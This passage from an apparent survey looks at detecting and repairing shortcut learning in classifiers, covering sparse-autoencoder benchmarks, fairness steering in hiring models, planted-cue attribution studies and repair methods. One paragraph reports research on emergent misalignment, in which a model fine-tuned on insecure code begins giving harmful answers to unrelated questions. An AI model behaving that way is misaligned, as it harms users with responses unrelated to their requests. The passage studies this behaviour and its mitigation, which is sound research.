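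In the usual version, spurious correlation removal (SCR), a second probe learns to predict the unwanted attribute, and the procedure switches off the features that contribute most to that probe, without a person reading them. This requires labels for the attribute, so SCR measures how cleanly switching off features removes a known shortcut. It doesn't measure whether anyone would have found the shortcut.

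*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included SCR in a suite of eight tests and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, beat other designs by 30% to 40% on SCR and one related test. For most other designs, the score fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, which makes it harder to isolate. Matryoshka autoencoders showed no advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

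Scores for a single autoencoder can be far below what SHIFT achieved. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a widely used 65,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times, with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.174 with ten features switched off and 0.351 with 500 switched off, which closed only about a third of the gap. The results aren't directly comparable with SHIFT's, because the benchmark switches off features in only one layer, while Marks and colleagues removed features throughout a much smaller model and chose them by human inspection.

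The benchmark may also be a poor measure of how good an autoencoder is. Chanin found that SCR with 500 features off fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. With ten features off, the standard setting, it fell for two of the four autoencoders. He also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations composed of 16,384 known features, so that he could compare SCR with how well each autoencoder had recovered those features. The correlation was +0.65 with ten features off, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Even at the standard setting, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR.

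This weakens two other results from 2026. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, report that combining several autoencoders removes spurious correlations better than a single one does. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tied the weights that detect each feature more closely to the weights that write it back. This raised SCR at every setting on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B only when more than about 110 features were active at a time. Both methods also reconstruct activations more accurately, and that result doesn't depend on SCR. But a higher SCR is not good evidence that a method would help a developer repair a classifier, especially if the improvement is small. Chanin estimates that the SCR scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.031 with ten features switched off, or 0.086 with 500, for the difference to be reliable.

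### When removing suspicious features gains little

SHIFT worked on a dataset in which one shortcut accounted for nearly all the errors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried a similar repair on classifiers that fail for less obvious reasons. They trained probes for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on autoencoder features of those activations. For eight tasks, they also had test data that differed from the training data, such as texts translated into another language. On these data, the probes on autoencoder features often lost more accuracy than plain logistic regression on the activations.

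One possible explanation was that the feature probes relied on shortcuts. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose three tasks on which these probes had done badly and looked at the eight most informative features for each. One language model described each feature, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, placing features that looked spurious last. In a task on whether a sentence contains the words "living room", the top-ranked feature detected mentions of living rooms, and the last one detected objects related to scientific experiments. The researchers then dropped features from the bottom of the list.

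Reducing the probe from eight features to one raised its AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a logical-entailment task. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

These gains are small compared with what the probes had lost. The living-room feature's AUC fell by 0.35, from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English words and not at all to the French. Removing spurious features can't fix a classifier whose relevant features fail on the new data. This feature was relevant to the task, so any sensible reader would have kept it, but it was too narrow to work in French.

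The automatic descriptions could also mislead a reader. In a task about places in Italy, one feature identified the right examples with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone using SHIFT who relied on that description would have switched off the probe's best feature. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the passages themselves, which is feasible for 67 features but takes more work for thousands.

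Inspecting the features revealed faults in two datasets. In a task that asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, an established test of grammar, a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the official labels. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the official label in 25% of cases.

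Kantamneni and colleagues could have found both faults without a sparse autoencoder. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. When they ran the probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million words and word fragments from other sources, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the case for sparse autoencoders but not for inspection in general, because a probe also uses the model's internal activations. A developer who thought to check could have found the full-stop problem without any model, by counting the last characters of the texts in each class. Kantamneni and colleagues don't report a repaired classifier for either dataset, so neither discovery is a complete case of inspection leading to a fix.

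### Removing directions instead of single features

Another way to repair a model is to remove a concept vector, which doesn't depend on a single narrow feature. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this method on language models that decide which job applicants to interview. They varied the applicants' apparent race and gender and compared interview rates.

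The researchers compared their internal fix with a prompt telling the model not to discriminate. Such prompts had seemed to work in simple tests, but they failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. As with Amazon's hiring tool, deleting names would not have reliably fixed this, because the models could also infer an applicant's background from their college.

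To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from a simple artificial dataset. While each model ran, they held its activations at a fixed value along these directions, much as the formula for deleting a concept does. The differences usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models kept most of their general performance. Testing had revealed the bias, but the repair required access to the models' activations. Commercial models such as GPT-4o had the same bias, but only a company with that access could repair them this way. The bias may not be a shortcut in the strict sense, since it need not come from a correlation between race or gender and the right answers in the training data.

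Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Researchers first identify directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. The method then sets the activations along these directions to zero throughout training, so the model can't lower its loss by relying on them. SHIFT's retraining step similarly keeps unwanted features off while the classifier learns.

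The researchers tested the method on three tasks. One involved emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation reduced these answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The natural alternative that doesn't require looking inside the model is to add training examples that show the intended behaviour, but concept ablation is meant for cases where this is impractical. The tenfold reduction is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer who can write such examples can't infer from it which approach would work better.

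### Finding the shortcut in the text instead

A text classifier's shortcuts are often words or patterns that a computer can search for directly. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built an automated system that looks for them without reading the classifier's activations. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.

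The system runs this code on the training data and keeps patterns that are strongly associated with a label. It measures the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It then repeats the test on held-out examples. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds ratio between "never" and the contradiction label is 2.86.

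An association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses the pattern. The system therefore asks a language model to rewrite texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same, while a second model checks the result. For each pair, it computes the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label y:

$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x)$$

If the average is clearly negative, the classifier relied on the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. But a rewrite can change more than the pattern, and the system often removes several patterns at once, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one pattern.

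The system selected ten patterns from MultiNLI, including word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second. Of two common language models, BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, though its odds ratio was about 10. On two sets of film reviews, the system found many words associated with positive or negative labels, but replacing them without changing the sentiment had no significant effect on BERT's answers. A developer who debiased a model against every correlated word would therefore waste effort on cues the model doesn't use.

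For the repair, the system uses the patterns to divide the training data into groups, and other researchers' methods retrain the classifier with these groups. The table gives the results on HANS, a test designed to defeat word overlap, and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a cue for toxicity:

| Model and test | Ordinary training | After repair |
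|---|---|---|
| BERT, HANS accuracy | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa, HANS accuracy | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| BERT, CivilComments worst group | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa, CivilComments worst group | 55.7% | 72.1% |

These are the best results among several repair methods, averaged over three runs. The method that worked best on HANS did comparatively badly on CivilComments, and vice versa. Retraining only the last layer worked best on CivilComments, where it brought BERT slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand.

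Ravuru and Srivastava also compared their search with simpler ones on CivilComments, repairing BERT the same way each time. Counting which single words go with each label, or taking a language model's suggestions without testing them, gave a worst-group accuracy of about 65%. Word counts with the same statistical checks reached 68.2%, and the full system reached 71.8%. The simple word counts found only insults, while the full system found six of the eight demographic groups in the test without using any demographic labels. But with another repair method, the word counts did better by 3.4 points.

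So a developer can find and repair at least some shortcuts in text without interpreting any internal feature, although retraining the last layer still requires the model's weights and activations. Like the SHIFT experiment, this one doesn't show that the method would find a shortcut nobody suspected. The biases in MultiNLI and CivilComments were well known, and the language model that suggested the patterns may have learned about them from published papers.

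The system also can't find shortcuts that are hard to describe in code, such as a text's topic or style. Internal features might reveal those, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not compare their search with one that reads features. Their repair also needs some examples that break the pattern. The system could easily have suggested the word "she" for the biographies that Marks and colleagues used for training, but those included no male nurses or female professors to balance the groups with. Switching off internal features still works on such data. Rewriting every biography with the other gender's names and pronouns might also work, and it requires no access to the model.

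## Experiments with planted shortcuts: do the tools find them?

Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts a real model uses, so auditors can count the ones a tool finds but not the ones it misses. Researchers can count both if they plant the shortcuts themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, check that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the tool reveals it. They can also run the tool on a model trained without the mark to check for false alarms.

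### Confirming a suspected cue and finding an unknown one

A developer who suspects that a network uses a hospital's tag can draw heatmaps for X-rays with the tag and check the corner where it appears. Without that suspicion, the developer has to notice the tag among everything else in the heatmaps and recognise it as a problem. In many successful demonstrations, such as those with the coloured plasters and the biographies, the researchers already knew the cue. These demonstrations are evidence that researchers can use a tool to confirm a shortcut they suspect, but not that the tool would have led them to one they didn't suspect.

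Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested both uses in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each dataset, they added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

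To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to the marked class j, added the cue c and counted how often the answer changed to j:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\text{answer for } x+c \text{ is } j\ \big|\ \text{answer for } x \text{ is not } j\big)$$

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

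### Heatmaps of shortcut networks and clean networks

The researchers tried four attribution methods based on gradients. They compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ideal heatmap for a network that relies on the tag highlights the tag and nothing else. The table shows how similar the real heatmaps were to this ideal when the tag was in the image:

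| Method | Bone age, shortcut network | Bone age, clean network | Dog breeds, shortcut network | Dog breeds, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, so they can support a suspicion that a network uses the shortcut. But they also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For dog breeds, the clean network's plain-gradient heatmaps were closer to the ideal than those of the network with the shortcut. Someone who looked at a single network's heatmaps could not have told whether it relied on the tag.

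Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by comparing the heatmaps of clean and shortcut networks on images without the tag. They concluded that the heatmaps gave no warning, but with three of the methods the heatmaps did differ between the two kinds of network. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which counts as weak on the researchers' own scale. A developer couldn't do much with this difference, because she has no clean network to compare hers with. Two clean networks trained separately might also produce different heatmaps, and the main results don't include that comparison.

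This also interprets "not knowing the cue" strictly, since a developer who looks through heatmaps of the training images will come across some with the tag, as happened with the horse watermark. Missing the background blur is a more worrying failure, because none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it even on blurred images.

Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when researchers tested for those concepts, and they correctly showed no reliance on them in clean networks. They struggled with the blur even when researchers tested for it. When nobody tested for the planted cue, the scores for other concepts, such as clinical ones, did not differ significantly between clean and shortcut networks. A non-significant test doesn't prove that the scores are the same, but it would have given a developer no reason to investigate.

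The third kind of explanation ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. For an image with the cue, more of the top-ranked images also had the cue when the network relied on it than when it didn't. A developer who didn't know about the cue might find the ranking reassuring, because those images all belong to the class the network predicted.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

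Similarity scores can't establish what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

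| | Clean, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Clean, warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept vectors rated the shortcut network below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know what to look for, which is true if success means rejecting the network. But unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept vectors rated the shortcut network one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations seem to have caused some doubt, which might be enough to make a careful team run further tests. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both networks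 equally, so they only made people more cautious.

### Information that people cannot see

A person may overlook something in an explanation. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the person with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 200 networks on simple computer-drawn shapes, 100 with the cue and 100 without it. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to predict whether a network relies on the cue, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

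The idea comes from information theory. If both kinds of network produce the same range of explanations, no reader can tell them apart, however skilled. Measured in bits, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach is

$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{JS}$$

where D_JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers usually stayed too far from this limit to estimate D_JS, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. High accuracy proves that the explanations contain the information, while low accuracy may just mean that the classifier was poor.

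On one set of shapes, the classifier identified the networks from their heatmaps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy, depending on the cue. It was almost as accurate on images that lacked the cue and came from classes that had never had it, where the heatmaps show nothing a person would notice. On the other set, its accuracy with heatmaps was 71.7% to 83.1%.

This result counts against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown cue, but it doesn't help developers much yet. The classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the cue it was meant to detect, so somebody had to know the cue already. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of training on marked images rather than reliance on the mark. The experiment didn't test whether a classifier can recognise a cue that was missing from its own training, which it would have to do to find unknown shortcuts.

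Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores. On their simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal, against 1.000 for perfect ones. Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity below 0.001 between two images of random noise. The index evidently depends heavily on the images and how researchers process them, so a score of 0.65 means little on its own. Comparing shortcut and clean networks within one dataset is safer, and that comparison exposed the false alarms.

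### A watermark that carries no information

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined these false alarms more closely. They took photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and varied which ones had a translucent watermark to create three training conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a shortcut. In the second, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the label. In the third, no image had it. They trained 25 networks in each condition, using five splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

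They then drew heatmaps for every test image with and without the watermark, and compared the average size of the attribution a on the watermark's pixels W with the average over all D pixels of the image:

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}$$

The table gives the AUC on two test sets and the RIW on dog photographs with the watermark. An RIW of 2 means the watermark received twice as much attribution per pixel as the whole image. The last two columns are for variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

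| Training images with the watermark | AUC, 80/20 test | AUC, 50/50 test | RIW, integrated gradients | RIW, LRP-ε | RIW, LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.94 |
| 50% of dogs, 50% of cats | 0.887 | 0.886 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.62 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 2.31 | 2.17 | 2.87 |

The AUCs clearly separate the first two conditions. The first network's AUC fell by 0.133 when the watermark stopped predicting the label, and the second's fell by 0.001. The heatmaps barely differ between these conditions. The watermark received about 1.8 or 1.9 times the average attribution when it was a shortcut and about 1.6 times when it was useless. It received the most from networks trained without it. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave it 1.58 times the average.

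Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. Across the five attribution methods they tested, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67%, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. The first result is expected, since even a method that works should give more weight to a watermark when one is present. The second result counts against the methods, because the effect of training, though statistically reliable over 1,440 test images, is too small to see in the heatmaps of a single network.

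This is partly because a pixel's score often depends on its value, as in gradient-times-input, and bright pixels normally have high values. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate. But a watermark pixel with a value of 0.9 now had a value of 0.1, so a gradient of the same size gave it only a ninth of the score. In networks that used the watermark as a shortcut, LRP-ε and two other methods now gave the watermark's area less weight when the watermark was present than when it was absent, although it still stood out with LRP-αβ.

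A second experiment used a cue that covers the whole image. The researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs in a training set. The AUC of the resulting networks fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when brightness no longer matched the class. For all but one of the methods, the attribution to brightness depended on the test image's brightness and hardly at all on whether the network had learned the shortcut.

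The experiments used only small networks of one standard type and ran the attribution methods only at their default settings. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of the attributions. If a network uses the watermark as a shortcut, the watermark should push the answer towards "dog" on every image, but in the 50/50 network there is no reason to expect it to favour either class. Signed scores might therefore have separated the networks better.

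An attribution method can also be right to highlight a watermark. The 50/50 network may use the watermark's pixels to correct for the way it covers part of the animal. Clark and colleagues call such an input a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the label but helps the network use the inputs that do. A heatmap that highlights a suppressor accurately reflects the network's calculation, but a developer who then stopped the network from using it would be removing something useful.

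A highlighted watermark doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut. This also affects methods that build on heatmaps, such as SpRAy, which might well form a cluster of watermarked images even for a network that doesn't use the watermark to choose the class. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier successes.

### Confirming with an intervention

The best reply to the salience study is that a heatmap only has to suggest where to look, because an intervention can then test whether the cue matters. The horse watermark case includes such a test, so the study doesn't overturn it. The study does weaken cases that rest on heatmaps alone, such as the word "PORTABLE" on the X-rays.

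The intervention has to measure the direction of the change as well as its size. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on plain photographs and 0.871 when half the photographs had a watermark. These networks had no shortcut, so their performance presumably dropped because the watermark was unfamiliar and hid part of the picture. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues avoids confusing such a drop with a shortcut because it counts only changes towards the class associated with the cue.

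But the intervention needs only the network's outputs, so the heatmap was useful only for identifying the watermark as something to test. An edge filter would have highlighted the same pixels, and a quick look at the photographs would also have revealed the watermark. Heatmaps are more useful when the cue is inconspicuous or a dataset contains too many marks to test one by one. If they highlight every conspicuous mark regardless of whether the network uses it, a developer has to run many tests for each shortcut found. That may be acceptable when pasting a mark takes minutes, but it doesn't help with shortcuts such as a blurred background or a change in brightness, which heatmaps did not reliably reveal.

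### Laughter as a cue for applause

An automated system for audio classifiers did better at naming unknown cues. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. They planted cues by choosing recordings in which a second sound naturally occurred alongside one of the five. For example, one network learned applause only from clips that also contained laughter.

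The system splits each clip into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences random sets of them and records how the network's answer changes. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, describe what remains. A language model then reads the descriptions for 30 clips per class and lists sounds that recur in that class but not in others. A sound stays on the list if at least three of the six models support it. The system receives no hints about the cue.

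To find out which shortcuts the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on clips without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on the target class and the accuracy on all other clips, so random guessing would score 0.5. The fourth column shows the scores for a network trained on clips without the cue.

| Sound and cue | Tested with cue | Tested without cue | Trained and tested without cue | Cue on the system's list |
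|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.899 | Yes, "laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.807 | Yes, "male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | Yes, "speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.762 | No, only "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.856 | No |

Four networks had learned the shortcut, and the system named three of the cues. Every dog clip in the fifth network's training set contained a ticking clock, but the network did not use it, and the system correctly left it out. A system that only described whole clips might well have listed the clock, so the omission suggests that this one does more, though a ticking clock may also be harder to hear than laughter.

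A person still has to judge the list. For the network trained on applause without laughter, the list included "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "beep" to music that the system had cut off abruptly, and "explosion" to an audio-language model mistaking applause for a blast. They also tested only five pairs of sounds, and the detailed results are for one of the twelve settings they tried.

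The table also gives a rough estimate of how much a repair would help. On clips without the cue, the networks trained without it scored 0.25 higher for liquids, but only 0.03 higher for applause and 0.04 higher for cars. Two of the three cues that the system named therefore lowered the scores only slightly. Like LIME, the system needs only the network's outputs for altered inputs, so its success counts in favour of input-output testing.

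### Several shortcuts in one vision model

A network may use different cues on different images, and averaging heatmaps over a whole dataset can hide this. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, sort images by where the shortcut appears. Their method requires a suspected attribute, such as gender in photographs of faces, and three networks: the network under examination, a reference network trained for the same task on data approximately balanced for the attribute, and a network that predicts the attribute.

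For each image, the method divides the three heatmaps into blocks and ranks the blocks by attribution, which gives three lists: u for the network under examination, w for the reference and v for the attribute network. It then removes from u and v whatever a linear regression on w can predict, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}}=\operatorname{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}\big)$$

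A high value means that the network being examined and the attribute network share a pattern of attention that the reference doesn't explain. The blocks' shares of the correlation form a map of the shortcut. Repeating the calculation with the roles of v and w swapped gives a map of the evidence for the task. Clustering the pairs of maps produces the shortcut groups.

The reference network partly corrects for salience. A conspicuous watermark should stand out in the heatmaps of all three networks, so removing what the reference heatmap accounts for should remove much of the false alarm. The maps still need careful reading, because a block also counts as part of the shortcut if the other two networks both gave it less weight than expected.

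Achara and colleagues applied the method to five datasets, including CelebA, Waterbirds and the skin-lesion dataset ISIC 2019. They found several distinct patterns within single datasets, with different error rates. When they reviewed images from the riskiest groups first, they found a large proportion of a network's mistakes. They also weakened the regions of the networks' internal activations tied to the shortcut and strengthened those tied to the task, which generally reduced performance differences between subgroups.

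This method is better suited to examining a known cue in detail than to finding an unknown one, because someone has to name the attribute and label the images for it. The reference network has also learned from balanced data, so a developer who can train it could consider using it instead of the original. The method makes most sense if the original network is clearly better in other respects, for instance because balancing left too little training data for the reference network.

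### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that developers should judge a model by how it reaches its answers as well as by its test scores. But they say a claim about a model's internals must be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning repeated analyses identify the same mechanism; and predictive, meaning it leads to correct expectations about new inputs.

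| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they don't cover heatmaps like those in the watermark experiments. None of the four methods meets all three standards. Although Lee and colleagues want interpretation to play a larger part in evaluation, they also describe detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods. They cite, among other work, the mixed results that Kantamneni and colleagues got with sparse autoencoders.

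Their main example is a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. Researchers find an internal unit that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The unit may detect doctors, which would be a shortcut, or men, which would be correct. Both descriptions fit every sentence in the data, so examining more of those sentences can't show which is right.

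The correlation that hides a shortcut from an internal test can therefore also hide it from someone reading the model's features. Only sentences that break the correlation, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish the two descriptions. A developer could write a few dozen of these in an afternoon, far fewer than she would need to retrain the model, but she first has to suspect that gender and profession are entangled. Lee and colleagues hope researchers will eventually be able to detect such entanglement from the geometry of a model's activations before anyone has thought of the bias, but they do not report an experiment in which this worked.

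## Trials of repair: methods that use explanations against methods that do not

A developer who has identified a shortcut may be able to remove it without looking inside the model again. A job classifier trained on balanced biographies did about as well as the one that Marks and colleagues repaired by switching off 55 internal features and retraining. Repairs that use explanations take more work, so they are worthwhile only if they do better than simpler ones. In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared three repairs that use explanations with two that don't, applying all five to the same networks.

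### Penalising the wrong reasons

The explanation penalty that Rieger and colleagues used on skin images followed an earlier one. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the inputs that should not matter and penalised the network for being sensitive to them. With A_nd = 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, training minimises

$$\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

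where ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first term penalises wrong answers and the last one penalises large weights. The middle term is large when a small change to an irrelevant input would change the probabilities. Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because a network that is sure of its answer can have small gradients everywhere. Nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be.

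Researchers tested a penalty for relying on irrelevant parts of an image, using handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. A small network classified 96% of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 55% of the digits with squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, accuracy returned to about the level for ordinary digits.

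λ₁, which sets the strength of the penalty, is hard to choose. Developers normally pick such values on validation data, but these usually contain the same shortcut, so a weak penalty or none scores best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ reduced the network to guessing.

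They also proposed a version that requires no marks. It trains one network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a second network that has to rely on other inputs. After several rounds, a person reads the explanations and picks the network whose explanations are best. On the digits, the second network reached normal accuracy, although some later ones went back to using the squares. In principle, this procedure could expose a shortcut nobody suspected, but only if the shortcut and the true feature involve different inputs.

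A penalty on pixels is little use against a colour cast, which affects the same pixels as the object. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), which penalises sensitivity to a concept vector v inside the network instead:

$$L=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a\,[\,m\cdot f(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from the activations a, and m gives each class a weight. A developer can set that weight to zero for classes for which the concept is legitimate evidence.

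A linear final layer illustrates how RR-ClArC differs from the projective repair of Anders and colleagues. If a class score is w·a for activations a, its gradient is w, and RR-ClArC's penalty is proportional to (w·v)², where v is the direction of the cue. The projective repair removes the part of w along v and leaves the rest unchanged. RR-ClArC gradually pushes w·v towards zero while the cross-entropy term adjusts the other weights, so the network can learn to make up for the lost cue. *From Hope to Safety* reports that RR-ClArC gave the best trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on biased ones. The pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues could make networks focus on the object, but only when the cue was confined to one region.

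### Generating the missing examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. It needs a teacher, ideally a human expert, who can recognise the right class, but nobody has to name the cue or label which images contain it.

Suppose a network has learned to recognise smiling by a bold watermark, because most smiling faces in its training data have one. A counterfactual explainer alters a picture of an unsmiling face until the network classifies it as smiling. If the explainer has only darkened the watermark, a teacher labels the altered picture "not smiling", and the method adds it to the training set with that label. If the explainer has turned up the corners of the mouth, the teacher agrees with the network and the method discards the picture.

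The method therefore adds pictures of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, which is exactly the group that was scarce. After retraining, the process can start again. Developers can track progress without group labels through what the method's inventors call feedback accuracy:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{\text{counterfactuals on which the teacher agrees with the network}}{\text{all counterfactuals}}$$

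Distillation works even if the cue matches the label in every training image, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. None of the other repairs in the comparison works in that case. The two that don't use explanations require examples from every group, and RR-ClArC and the projective repair require at least one class that contains images both with and without the cue.

### Two repairs that use no explanations

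Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set D̂ in which all groups are the same size:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell\big(W\,a(x)+b,\;y\big)$$

The method uses the activations a(x) from the frozen layers below without requiring anyone to interpret them. It assumes that the network has learned the true feature and fails only because it gives too much weight to the shortcut. Every group in D̂ must be the same size, so the smallest group limits the size of D̂.

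Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big]$$

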